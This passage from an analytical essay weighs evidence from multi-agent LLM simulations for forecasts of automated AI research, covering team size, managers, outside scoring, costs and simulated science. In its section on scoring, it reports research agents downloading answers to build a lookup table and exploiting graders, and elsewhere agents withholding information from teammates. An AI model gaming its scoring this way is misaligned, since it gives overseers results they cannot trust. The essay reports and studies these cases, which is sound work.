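The multiplier grows very slowly, so 90 extra tries add less than one standard deviation. Assuming that both vary equally, a team of ten justifies using ten times as many agents if its average is at least 0.97 standard deviations above a single agent's. On this task, it was 2.3 standard deviations above. A single team of 100 has only one try, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so the second term vanishes, leaving only the team's average.

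On 9 of the 12 tasks, the formula correctly predicts whether teams win, but it can be far off on the size of the gain. On a task about placing advertisements, it predicted that teams would do 28% worse, but they did slightly better. Many of the single agents failed outright on that task, which raised the standard deviation without making a very high score any more likely. The formula helps explain why small teams win, but forecasters shouldn't use it to extrapolate.

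### Do teams get worse beyond a certain size?

On all four tasks with large teams, the average score was lower with 100 agents than with 64. This is the most direct evidence here of a ceiling on parallel work, but it comes from very few runs. Wang and colleagues ran two teams of each size per task, except for one task that had only one graded run with 100 agents. If team size made no difference, all four averages would still fall about one time in 16.

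The forum may also be part of the cause. These large teams wrote thousands of posts, but the forum's index listed only the newest 100 titles and whatever an agent had not yet read. Small teams always saw the full index. A better search tool might move the peak, much as Trammell expects better coordination technology to do.

Ten is not always the best team size, either. On Graph Node Classification, both teams of 50 reached the maximum score of 100, while 20 teams of five did no better than single agents. With smaller budgets, several tasks favoured teams of two to six. Park's result that the advantage grows from three agents to five is therefore compatible with a decline in larger teams, and Wang and colleagues found the advantage still growing up to about ten.

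Teams with a manager did worse than both ordinary teams and independent agents on all three tasks in the comparison. In the managed teams, one agent assigned the work and collected the reports, and the other nine did not communicate directly with each other. On the groundwater task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while ordinary teams averaged 76.5. Workers had to wait for the manager and could learn about each other's discoveries only through it.

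But the managed teams had no forum, so the comparison changed two things at once. A managed team whose members could still read each other's results might do much better. The experiment does show that giving agents an organization chart can do more harm than good, which is a useful warning for anyone impressed by the hierarchies that form in simulated towns.

### When each agent knows only part of the answer

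In both of these studies every agent had the whole problem, so a team would do at least as well as its best member if that member ignored the others. But agents in a large organization often depend on information that only their colleagues have. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of dependence with 30 computing problems, such as sorting a list or finding its largest number. Each agent received a different portion of the data and could communicate with the others by direct message, broadcast or shared file.

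The strongest of the three models, DeepSeek-V3.1, succeeded 61.2% of the time in groups of two and 18.1% in groups of 100. A reader could take this as the price of coordination, but the total amount of data grew with the group, so the problems got harder as well. Liu and colleagues therefore also gave all the data to a single agent. For the model GPT-OSS-120B, the groups lost this share of the single agent's success rate:

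| Agents | Combining simple totals | Passing results to neighbours | Everyone needs data from everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 31% | 49% |
| 10 | 33% | 70% | 85% |
| 50 | 46% | 80% | 100% |
| 100 | 50% | 62% | 100% |

Losses mostly increase with group size, and they are much larger when the agents depend more on each other. But on the simplest problems, the single agent's success rate also fell from 97% to 20% as the amount of data grew, and that drop accounts for more of the raw decline than coordination does.

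The agents usually found a sensible pattern of communication. When they needed a maximum, they sent their numbers to one agent, and when they needed running totals, they mostly wrote to their neighbours. They failed at deciding when they had enough information and at combining it. One agent in a group of 100 submitted its answer after hearing from only 28 others. In another run, 86 of 100 agents settled on one checksum and the rest submitted 11 different ones. On the hardest problems, groups in which one agent became the hub never succeeded, while a third of the others did.

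An agent could submit only once and never saw a score, so no agent could discover a mistake by trying an answer. The benchmark is also harsh because every member of the group had to give the full answer, while a research team needs only one member to find it. Liu and colleagues ran each configuration just once.

Copies of a model can share their files from the start, as Trammell points out, so this problem is smaller for them than for human staff. But a team that runs for weeks writes more than any one agent can read. Wang's teams of 100 reached that point within 12 hours. After that, agents know different things, so the losses in this benchmark become relevant.

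### Who keeps the score

Agents can also score their own work, and a report may describe those scores as measurements. AIRA2, a system built at Meta to do machine-learning research, provides a direct test of how self-assigned scores differ from measured ones. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) ran the system on 30 past contests from Kaggle, where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. They calculated the percentile each entry would have reached among the human entries, with 100 as the top.

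AIRA2 has eight workers, each an agent with its own graphics processor, and a shared database of candidate solutions. Whenever a worker is free, a coordinating program picks a candidate for it, usually one with a high score. The worker tries to improve this candidate or, 15% of the time, to combine it with another. The workers don't communicate directly, but they build on each other's results through the database.

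A separate program does the scoring. It divides the labelled data once, before the search begins, into 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for choosing the final entry. The workers see the labels for the training data only. They learn each submitted candidate's score on the data for guiding the search, and they can't report a score of their own. In a comparison version, the agents divided the data themselves and reported their own results, as earlier research agents did.

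| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight workers, outside scoring | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Eight workers, self-reported scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Eight workers, no sharing of candidates | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| One worker, outside scoring | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |

Hambardzumyan and colleagues report a gain from outside scoring of 13.0 percentile points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72. The gains calculated from the averages in the table are slightly larger, at 15.0 and 19.7. With self-reported scores, the agents made no progress in the last two days, although they kept running experiments throughout.

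Hambardzumyan and colleagues suspected that unreliable scoring made long searches go wrong, and they found little sign of overfitting, which earlier studies had blamed for similar failures. Overfitting would mean that the agents had fit their solutions to quirks of the data that guided them, but choosing the final entry by the score that had guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it by the untouched 10%. The problem was that each agent scored its solutions differently, so a lucky division of the data could make a mediocre solution look like the best one. Bugs had the same effect. In one contest, an agent mixed up text labels and numbers, and its scoring code reported a perfect result for any predictions. A search that relied on this score would never replace that solution with a better one.

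The versions without sharing show that a good verifier isn't enough on its own. After 72 hours, eight workers who always started from scratch did about as well as one worker who could build on earlier candidates. The paper also fits a curve to the effect of adding workers, but this comparison alone supports the idea that sharing verified progress helps in actual machine-learning work, without any conversation between agents.

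Outside scoring doesn't stop agents from cheating, so somebody still has to check how a research team got its result. On a second set of 20 research tasks, AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11, but when Hambardzumyan and colleagues read the code, they found clean methods in only six of those. On a task of financial questions, the agent had downloaded the answers and built a lookup table, which gave it a perfect score. Wang and colleagues also had to discard runs on two of their tasks because agents had exploited the scoring.

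### What a society without a verifier leaves open

A society of agents without a verifier can't show that a large group would do good research, even if its members exchange ideas, specialize and cite each other's findings. Xu's agents built up a library and got more than a thousand answers from it, but still made no progress on their problem.

A simulation without a task that could be scored can't show that a large group would do badly, either. With the same model and the same kind of shared log, Park's agents gained nothing over independent work on Terminal-Bench but a great deal on packing. The difference most likely came from the feedback they received. Altera reports that technical progress works best with less communication, and Tekofsky reports that one agent did about as well as the whole AI Village. In both cases, the extra agents may have had little to contribute, or they may have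 contributed something that nobody could recognize as an improvement. A forecaster who took these reports as evidence for a low parallelization exponent would be assuming the first explanation.

Finding the best size for a group also requires a task that can be scored. A town of a thousand agents may look lively even if adding another agent would make its work worse. Wang and colleagues could tentatively detect a decline between 64 and 100 agents only because every team had a score.

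In the studies with a verifier, communication helped most where agents could get a score quickly and with few resources, in several of Wang's tasks as often as every two minutes. Some AI research is like that, such as making code run faster or a model smaller. But a large training run may take weeks to produce a first useful score, and no program can score the choice of which problem to work on. For work like this, the gains measured so far are more likely to overstate than understate what communication would add.

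## Fourth check: how strong were the models and how long did they run?

An AI company that automated its research would run its best models for weeks or months. Most large simulations use cheaper models and last a few hours. Even a counted result on a scored task may therefore come from agents very different from those in a takeoff forecast.

### What a thousand agents cost

The cost of running a population is roughly:

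cost = agents × tokens per agent per hour × price per token × hours

A token is a word or part of a word. Suppose each agent reads and writes a million tokens an hour, and a million tokens cost $0.20 on a small model and $5 on a frontier model (one of the strongest available). These round numbers are illustrative. Real prices vary between companies, which charge more for the text a model writes than for the text it reads.

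| 1,000 agents running for | Small model | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | $600 | $15,000 |
| 1 week | $34,000 | $840,000 |
| 30 days | $144,000 | $3.6 million |

With $15,000, a researcher could run a thousand frontier agents for three hours, 18 frontier agents for a week, or a thousand small-model agents for three days.

The frontier figure is realistic for agents that do real work. The AI Village's monthly bill is roughly $8 per agent-hour, compared with $5 in the example. Agents in a simulated society cost much less because they make fewer and simpler decisions. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) puts a run with a thousand agents at tens of dollars and tens of hours. When Itkin had a DeepSeek model decide how much simulated households work and spend, 3,000 decisions cost $0.44. At that price, a thousand households could make 200 decisions each for about $30.

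Conversation between agents also raises the cost. If every agent reads what every other agent wrote, ten times as many agents means a hundred times as much reading. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) faced this problem in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, which studied agreement in groups of up to 1,000 agents. They timed most groups five times, but GPT-4 Turbo groups of 500 only three times and a group of 1,000 only once. They also left Claude 3 Opus, one of their strongest models, out of the comparison of group sizes because it cost too much.

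### Models and run lengths in the main simulations

| Simulation | Agents | Model | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative Agents | 25 | gpt-3.5-turbo | Two game days |
| OASIS | 1,000,000 | Llama-3-8B | 60 time steps, averaging 0.6 turns per user |
| AgentSociety (speed test) | 10,000 | DeepSeek-V3 | Single rounds of 8 minutes or more |
| Project Sid (largest published run) | 500 | GPT-4o | 2.5 hours |
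| Emergence World | 10 per town | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and others | 15 days |
| AI Village | Over 15 | A mixture, including leading models | Since April 2025, recently 20 hours a week |

OASIS used a weak model, but Project Sid used GPT-4o, one of the best models of its time. AgentSociety's DeepSeek-V3 was also strong when it came out, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 set the tile-packing record described under the third check. Project Sid's problem is its short runs. Its 500 agents worked for a total of about 1,250 agent-hours, nearly the same as a month of the AI Village, but no agent worked for longer than two and a half hours, so nothing that takes a day to develop could have appeared.

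GPT-4o is also more than two years old. Whether that matters depends on how much a group's behaviour changes when researchers replace the model.

### How large a group can agree

De Marzo and colleagues' experiment is a good test of this because the agents' task is so simple. Half of them start with option k and half with option z. A program picks an agent at random, shows it everyone else's current choice and prompts it to choose one of the two options. The agents remember nothing from earlier turns, and nobody tells them to agree. Each gets about ten turns.

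For nearly all of the ten models, one formula fits the choices well:

P = ½ × [tanh(β × m) + 1]

Here P is the chance that an agent picks k, and m is k's share of the group minus z's share. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, differs between models. When k leads by 60% to 40%, m is 0.2. An agent with a β of 1 then picks k 60% of the time, so the lead doesn't grow. With a β of 3 it picks k 77% of the time, and the lead keeps growing.

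Complete agreement needs a larger β in a larger group. Even if everyone else supports k, an agent still picks z with probability of about e^(−2β). A group of N agents therefore has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any moment, which is less than one only if β is above ½ ln N. This threshold is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

For most models, β also falls as the group grows, so there is a size beyond which agreement would take impractically long. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size tested. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku failed to agree in all 20 runs with 50 agents.

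Itkin repeated the measurement with newer models and found that β didn't decline at all for Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2. A forecaster who had seen only the Llama result might have concluded that AI organizations fail beyond a few dozen members. When Itkin added the vote count to GPT-4o's prompt, its β stopped declining too, which suggests that GPT-4o had trouble reading a narrow majority off a long list. De Marzo and colleagues had attributed the decline to the social setting because they saw no major differences in simple counting tasks, but changing the prompt is a more direct test.

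Itkin's limits aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because Itkin asks whether a lasting majority forms, which requires only a β above 1. DeepSeek's β stays near 1.9, so Itkin counts the model as having no limit. By the formula, a large DeepSeek group would settle at about 97% agreement, but unanimity would become difficult beyond about 45 agents.

Either way, a research organization could have a program count the votes. We also can't learn much about research from the result. When *Science Advances* published the study in 2026, De Marzo told Öz that it doesn't show agents can work together on complex tasks (*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, 2026).

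A result that holds for every model may also be uninformative. Itkin rebuilt EconAgent, a simulated economy known for reproducing two textbook economic patterns. One is Okun's law, under which output falls as unemployment rises. The program calculates output from the number of people working, so any model would reproduce this pattern. Itkin got an almost perfect correlation, −0.998, even when households decided whether to work by tossing a coin.

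The other pattern, the Phillips curve, in which higher unemployment goes with lower wage inflation, did depend on the agents. Itkin fitted a simple formula to DeepSeek's decisions and ran the economy with it. The correlation was −0.43 when DeepSeek answered directly and −0.73 when it reasoned first.

### When a team beats a single agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of teams across models. It compares a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and keeps the prompts, tools and total token budget the same.

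On a financial analysis benchmark, teams with a manager scored 80.8% higher than single agents. On a Minecraft-based planning benchmark, teams whose members didn't communicate scored 70.0% lower. The average effect across all benchmarks and teams was −0.3%.

The logs show why the two tasks differ. Agents can study a company's filings, regulation and operations separately and then combine their findings. But a single agent can craft a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting. Teams assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

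Kim and colleagues also report that adding agents lowers performance once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. If so, experiments with weak models will overstate how much teams help strong ones, because a stronger model exceeds that threshold on more kinds of tasks. Teams of strong models could still be useful if a company gave them harder problems.

The regression behind the 45% threshold gives it weak support. The threshold is one coefficient divided by another, and the first is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The second measures how the effect of extra agents changes with the single agent's score, and it is only suggestive after a correction for testing many effects. Kim and colleagues call this saturation their most robust finding, but the coefficient that passes both of their stricter tests shows only that teams score higher on tasks where single agents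 also score higher. Better support comes from two coding benchmarks, where the 45% rule matched 94% of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

Their full regression has 20 parameters and explains about 37% of the variation in results it wasn't fitted to (R² = 0.373). A version with four parameters, based on the language model's general ability and the numbers of tools and agents, explains 36%. The full version picks the best arrangement of agents 87% of the time, but it predicts scores poorly on a benchmark it wasn't fitted to, and applying it to AI research would require that kind of prediction.

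### The case for a manager

Kim and colleagues recommend central coordination for some tasks because a manager can catch mistakes. By their measure, errors grew 4.4-fold in teams with a manager and 17.2-fold in teams without communication. Wang and colleagues later found that a manager made teams worse, as described under the third check.

The earlier evidence is weaker than those numbers make it look. Kim and colleagues estimated the numbers from extra work recorded in the agents' logs, but the rate of failed tasks rose only 1.1- to 1.3-fold. Overall, teams with a manager succeeded 46.3% of the time, teams of equals 47.7% and single agents 46.6%.

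Their teams without communication also had an unusual handicap. A program pasted the members' answers together without choosing the best one, so nobody caught mistakes. In Wang's experiments, a verifier scored the answers, which left less for a manager to do. A manager may therefore be useful where there is no verifier, as long as it can recognize a bad answer.

Even within Kim's study, the effect of mixing strong and weak models under a manager depended on the model family. On a web-browsing benchmark, a team of Claude models with a weak manager and strong workers scored 0.42, compared with 0.32 for a team of only strong models. Mixing made teams of OpenAI and Google models worse.

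### Stronger models use colleagues differently

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of one to eight copies of the same model. The copies took turns for three rounds, each reading everything written so far, and the first copy gave the final answer. As the team grew, accuracy fell with models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, but often rose and then fell with models of 70 or 72 billion.

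The decline in small models fits the idea that agents must be fairly capable before they benefit from discussion. The exact peaks are less reliable. In one test, the larger Qwen model scored 60.8% on abstract algebra with two agents, 72.5% with four and 64.7% with eight. But Li and colleagues asked 17 questions three times each, so these scores mean 31, 37 and 33 correct answers out of 51, and chance could easily produce such differences. The questions also came from exams, and the agents had no experiments or tests to settle disagreements.

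Kim and colleagues found that the best team size also depends on the model. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked at a smaller size in teams without a manager. In both studies, the largest teams had only eight or nine agents.

Stronger models may also talk more without benefiting more from it. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) compares teams built on three OpenAI models, which are, from weakest to strongest, Luna, Terra and Sol. When the agents could message each other, Luna teams scored 4.4 to 7.1 points lower than without messaging, while Terra and Sol teams scored about the same. With minimal guidance, Sol teams wrote 3.4 times as much text as Luna teams. Most messages were status reports to a lead agent that would receive the workers' results anyway.

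### Ability doesn't guarantee cooperation

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested whether agents help each other when they lose nothing by helping. Ten copies of a model held 100 pieces of information between them. Each copy always had two tasks, each requiring four pieces, and a public directory showed who held what. The agents could request and send information without limit and were told to maximize the group's total revenue.

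A program that plays perfectly completes about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. The table gives each model's output as a percentage of that. To find out what went wrong, Yadav and colleagues also ran versions in which the program either made all the requests or answered all of them.

| Model | Agents do everything | Program makes the requests | Program answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
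| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 could clearly do the tasks, since it reached 95% when it was guaranteed the information it needed. But when its copies had to decide whether to share information, they withheld some of it. About 39% of their private notes mentioned withholding or bargaining, although the game had no market and no penalty for sharing.

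The result for the weaker o3-mini is harder to explain. It answered about 95% of requests in the normal game, yet its output dropped from 50% to 17% when the program made the requests. Yadav and colleagues attribute this to withholding as well. But the agents also submitted a smaller share of the tasks they had the information for, so the number of automatic requests may have overwhelmed them.

The comparison of o3 with o3-mini doesn't establish that stronger models cooperate less. Across all eight models, the correlation between general ability and output was 0.16, and with so few models the true relationship could be strongly positive or strongly negative. The failures could also be partly fixed. Paying agents a tenth of a task's value for each piece they shared nearly tripled o3's output, and three lines of explicit instructions doubled GPT-5-mini's. A company would find such fixes quickly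 if it measured its teams' output, so o3's 17% is a poor estimate of how much a well-run group of o3 agents could produce.

### What short runs hide

Yadav and colleagues also varied the length of the game. Copies of o3 completed 15 tasks in 10 rounds, 34 in 20 and 80 in 30, and they needed fewer messages per task in the longer games. GPT-4.1-mini completed about 11 tasks regardless of the length. Short games alone would have made the two models look much more alike than they were.

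Short runs can mislead a forecaster in either direction:

| What a short run hides | What would happen in a longer run | Error in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulation of results | Agents build on earlier discoveries | Too slow |
| Late payoff of coordination | Time spent on sharing is repaid | Too slow |
| Drift | Agents wander from the goal or keep false beliefs | Too fast |
| Memory limits | The team's records outgrow what an agent can read | Too fast |

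Accumulation matters most when a verifier protects it, as outside scoring did in AIRA2's three-day runs.

Coordination can take a long time to improve results. Kim and colleagues allowed an average of about 4,800 tokens per trial, less than ten pages of text. In Park and colleagues' puzzle games, communicating agents did worse than independent ones until each had written about 400,000 tokens. The tasks differ, but Kim's trials were so short that their losses from teamwork may be weak evidence about a team that works for a week. Communicating teams also used more tokens. By the end of the puzzle games, they had written nearly twice as many as the same number of independent agents.

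Drift hurts a team more the longer it runs. Suppose a group has a 1% chance each hour of adopting a false belief that it never corrects, as the AI Village did with its imaginary endorsement from a charity. The chance of this happening is 3% in a three-hour run and about 82% in a week of continuous work. Memory limits also become a bigger problem over time, and large teams such as Wang's reach them sooner.

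These errors don't necessarily cancel out. I expect short runs to understate what a team can do in research with quick, reliable scores. When feedback is slow or the agents judge their own work, drift could easily outweigh accumulation.

### Discounting a result

A rough rule is to halve the weight of a result for each model generation between the experiment and the forecast, and again for each tenfold difference in running time:

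weight = ½^(g + log₁₀(H/h))

Here g is the number of model generations, H is the length of the work in the forecast and h is the length of the experiment. The forecaster then moves the old estimate towards the new result by that fraction. The halving is a judgement, and a forecaster who expects models to change less between generations could use a smaller reduction.

Evidence from the experiment itself should override the rule. If a result has held steady over several generations of models, it can be trusted almost as much for the next one. A result that disappears with a newer model, as the limit on agreement did, should not be treated as a general fact about AI groups. The same applies to running time. Anyone who reruns an old simulation on a newer model should also repeat the second check, because newer models recognize more experiments.

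Suppose a forecaster uses a parallelization exponent of 0.6 for a month of continuous research, and a 2.5-hour experiment on GPT-4o measures 0.3. The month is 288 times as long as the experiment. If we also count GPT-4o as two generations old, the result gets a weight of about 5% and lowers the estimate only to 0.59. The same measurement from a 72-hour experiment on a model one generation old would get a weight of 25% and lower the estimate to about 0.53.

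## The four checks applied to simulated scientific communities

In some simulations, the agents are scientists who pick topics, form teams, submit papers and review each other's work. In the most detailed version, they also leave science when their money runs out. These simulations resemble an automated research organization more than a simulated town of pharmacists and farmers does, so a forecaster is more likely to trust them.

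Most simulated scientific communities leave out the experiments, so their builders have judged research quality using language-model reviewers, human raters, formulas or resemblance to real papers.

### Ten years of simulated careers

The largest of these simulations comes from Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Utopia*. They ran 61 separate worlds, mostly for ten simulated years each, with over 40,000 researchers in total. Each year has six phases:

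1. Researchers without a current project choose one of 53 research directions and may look for collaborators. A project lasts one to three years and costs 10 units of budget a year.
2. Researchers submit papers, but they don't write them. The program retrieves real computer science papers from the matching calendar year, and each agent picks one to submit as its own.
3. Three agents review each submission. They see its title, abstract and topic labels, and score it from 1 to 5.
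4. Each conference accepts its highest-scoring submissions, normally the top 30%. Other researchers can then cite them.
5. University researchers apply for grants of 20 units. Funding agents rank the applications, and either the top 10% or the top 23% succeed, depending on the programme.
6. Researchers decide whether to abandon their rejected papers or pay 5 units to try again. Anyone whose budget runs out leaves.

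Jin and colleagues then changed one rule at a time and compared otherwise matched worlds. In one set of four, they varied whether new researchers arrived and whether authors could resubmit rejected papers:

| | Submissions in year 10 | Reviews per active reviewer in year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 193 | 2.25 |
| New researchers | 364 | 2.07 |
| Resubmission | 489 | 6.64 |
| Both | 867 | 5.48 |

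Resubmission roughly triples the reviewing workload, while new researchers hardly change it because they also review. In another experiment, researchers could submit two papers per project instead of one. Grants grew with demand and accepted papers rose by 69%, but the share of the original researchers still active after ten years fell from 49% to 29%.

The team also compared research strategies. Agents who stayed within their expertise got 39.2% of their papers accepted, compared with 37.2% for those who explored nearby topics and 29.8% for those who moved to distant ones. Agents who explored nearby topics were slightly more likely to produce a highly cited paper than those who stayed within their expertise.

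The workload and career figures do well on the first check because the program reads them from its own records. But acceptance is judged by Qwen3-32B, the open model that also plays all the researchers. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that language models' reviews focus more on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with expert reviews. This could partly explain why acceptance in Science Utopia fell from 48.0% for papers closest to the author's earlier work to 21.8% for those furthest from it.

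The results of the second check are mixed. Comparing matched worlds is a good way to isolate a rule's effect, but some of the patterns within a world come straight from its settings. For example, Jin and colleagues report that review scores stayed stable, with 62% to 72% of them between 2.0 and 2.5, but the reviewers had been instructed to place more than 60% of papers at about that level or below. About half of the researchers in the three largest worlds left within ten years, but each had started with 100 units, exactly enough for ten years of projects if they won no grants and made no resubmissions. A larger starting budget would presumably have kept more of them.

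Simple arithmetic can approximate even the resubmission result, with little need for simulated agents. If conferences accept 30% of papers and authors resubmit 84% of the rest each time, the average paper is submitted 1 ÷ (1 − 0.7 × 0.84) times, or about 2.4. The simulated world with resubmission but no new researchers had the same resubmission rate and reached 2.8 submissions per new paper by year ten.

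Science Utopia fails the third check. Every paper in the simulation existed before it began, so when researchers publish 69% more, they have only taken more abstracts from the archive. Jin and colleagues themselves warn that, in one of their comparisons, higher submission and review counts aren't independent evidence of more or better research.

It does poorly on the fourth check too. One mid-sized model plays everyone, and a simulated decade contains less work than it seems to. Across all the worlds, researchers averaged about half a manuscript and three short reviews per simulated year.

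### Discoveries by random draw

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Liquidity Agents*, built a community in which agents do solve research problems, but only in the sense that the program marks the problems as solved. The agents choose whether to do research, publish, collaborate or replicate a result. A formula then gives the chance of success, which for research at the standard cost is 50% before any bonus, and a random draw settles the matter. (This isn't the Wu team that found a lack of variety in simulated populations.)

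A community of 10 agents solved 134 of 510 problems, and one of 18 agents, running twice as long, solved 360. The larger community had 1.8 times as many agents and solved 2.7 times as many problems, but these ratios don't give a parallelization exponent, because the smaller community had no physicists or computer scientists. Both communities solved exactly the problems that their disciplines and the built-in list of prerequisites allowed, and circular prerequisites made 150 problems unsolvable by any community. Anyone with the problem list could therefore have calculated both totals in advance.

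The team also concludes that verification is the bottleneck in these communities, because no replication succeeded. There were only six recorded attempts, all in the larger community. By the program's formula, the chance that all six would fail was about 37%.

This simulation passes the first check and fails the second and third. The fourth hardly matters, because a more capable model would still depend on the same random draws.

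### What a novelty score measures

*Many Heads Are Better Than One* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes VirSci, a system in which agents take on the publication records of real scientists, with the names hidden. A leader invites collaborators, and the team agrees on a topic, proposes ideas, votes for the most novel one and, as the last step, writes an abstract.

VirSci's two best-known results use different measures of novelty. For the first, ten PhD students rated abstracts from 1 to 10 on whether the idea was creative and different from existing work, without knowing which system had written them. Teams of four GPT-4o agents averaged 5.24, while an early version of the AI Scientist, working as a single agent with a similar amount of computation, averaged 4.94. With Llama 3.1 8B instead of GPT-4o, the teams averaged 4.08. Changing the model therefore made nearly four times as much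 difference as changing the system.

The second result, that teams of eight do best, comes from a formula:

novelty = (distance from earlier papers × citations of similar later papers) ÷ distance from later papers

The program represents each abstract as a point in a space where texts with similar meanings are close together, then finds the five nearest earlier papers and the five nearest later ones. An abstract scores well if it differs from the earlier papers and resembles later papers that were widely cited. The score measures how well the abstract anticipates where the field went. It uses the later papers' citations, not the abstract's own, and an abstract can score well even if its method would never work.

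Su and colleagues checked the formula against human novelty ratings of 200 abstracts and found a correlation of 0.52, so the formula accounts for about 27% of the variation in the ratings. They also tested whether the later papers might have been in the model's training data. With papers published after that data ended, the best score for a team of four fell slightly, from 3.40 to 3.35.

The scores are erratic, however. Teams of four scored 1.75 after one round of discussion, 0.90 after two, 2.36 after three and 3.40 after five, even though each figure averages 20 runs. It is hard to see why a second round would halve the novelty of an idea and a third would more than double it. Su and colleagues attribute the decline after five rounds partly to fatigue, which language models don't suffer from. A team of eight also makes about twice as many model calls as a team of four, so its higher score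 doesn't show that the extra members were worth the extra calls.

VirSci does best on the second check, since asking agents for novel ideas doesn't tell them which team size should win. It fails the first, even where a program calculates the score, because different wording would change the result. It fails the third because nobody tries out the ideas. On the fourth, the default model is the small Llama, and a run with four agents takes about ten minutes.

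### Prompts that decided which team won

*Beyond Brainstorming* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether leadership and the mix of expertise affect the quality of research proposals. Agents discussed a topic for four rounds and wrote a proposal in the fifth. Each kind of team produced 1,000 proposals, which the model Qwen3-32B scored out of 10. A lone agent's proposals averaged 7.75.

| Team of three | Difference from the lone agent | What the prompts told the agents |
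|---|---|---|
| Equals | +0.46 | A group discussion covers more knowledge |
| A leader and two collaborators | +0.57 | The leader has deep expertise |
| Mixed seniority | +0.73 | The senior expert should add an idea that the discussion missed |
| Three disciplines | +0.77 | The final method should be one that no participant could have found alone |
| First-year PhD students | −0.02 | They have limited knowledge and shouldn't write beyond their level |

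Chen and colleagues told the lone agent in its prompt that its knowledge was limited because it was working alone, and asked it for a proposal that reflected one person's narrower perspective and admitted this in every section. But all the agents ran on the same model, DeepSeek-V3, so they had the same knowledge whether they played students or the senior expert, and whether they worked alone or in a group. Chen and colleagues conclude that expertise is essential, but their experiment mainly shows that DeepSeek-V3 will write a weaker proposal when told to.

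Two human reviewers preferred the group's proposal in 35 of 40 pairs. The comparison was officially blind, but the prompts required group proposals to credit points to "Participant 2" and "Participant 3". Unless someone removed them, these references would have shown the reviewers which proposals came from the group.

The leader's benefit is also smaller than it looks. Compared with a group of equals, a leader added 0.11 points with Qwen as the judge and 0.02 with a second judge, o1-mini. Increasing the group from three agents to four or five made almost no difference, with scores of 8.09, 8.10 and 8.09 after eight rounds.

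*Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (Ueda, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) made a comparison that was fairer to the single agent. In its baseline, one model proposed, criticized and revised ideas. Adding parallel critics made the ideas slightly less repetitive. But when GPT-4 judged the proposals, those from versions with more critics took only 41% to 50% of the top places, where 50% would mean no difference. The models and scoring differ from those in the leadership study, but the result suggests that much of the group advantage in that study came from the prompts.

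The leadership study fails the second check so badly that passing the others would not make up for it. It also fails the first and third, because its outcome is a rating of proposals that nobody carried out. DeepSeek-V3 was a strong model for its time, but a five-round discussion is very short.

### What happened when people carried out the ideas

A high rating would still be useful if highly rated proposals usually led to good research. To test this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea from either a human expert or an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers each spent an average of 103 hours implementing their idea and wrote a short paper on the results. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

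| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas were clearly ahead on all four measures as proposals. After people carried them out, they were behind on all four, although with so few projects these final differences could be due to chance. The larger fall in the AI ideas' scores is statistically significant on every measure.

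The reviewers' comments help to explain the fall. Reviewers who read only the proposals often assumed that the method would work. Those who read the finished papers could see whether it had, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. To save time and money, the researchers used automatic scoring instead of the proposed studies with human participants for 6 of the 24 AI ideas. Some AI proposals had gained credit for those ambitious studies, but leaving out the 6 ideas didn't change the conclusions.

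The study covers only prompting techniques, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now several generations old. Newer models may be better at proposing ideas that work. But part of the problem is that even expert reviewers couldn't tell from a proposal how the research would turn out.

VirSci and the leadership study compare AI proposals with other AI proposals, so scores on both sides might fall by about the same amount after execution, and the teams might stay ahead. The more serious problem is that Si and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between an idea's scores before and after execution. Among the AI ideas, those rated most exciting beforehand even tended to be rated less exciting afterwards. A lead of 0.3 or 0.5 points at the proposal stage is therefore very weak evidence that a team would have done better research.

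### Reconstructing papers and building on them

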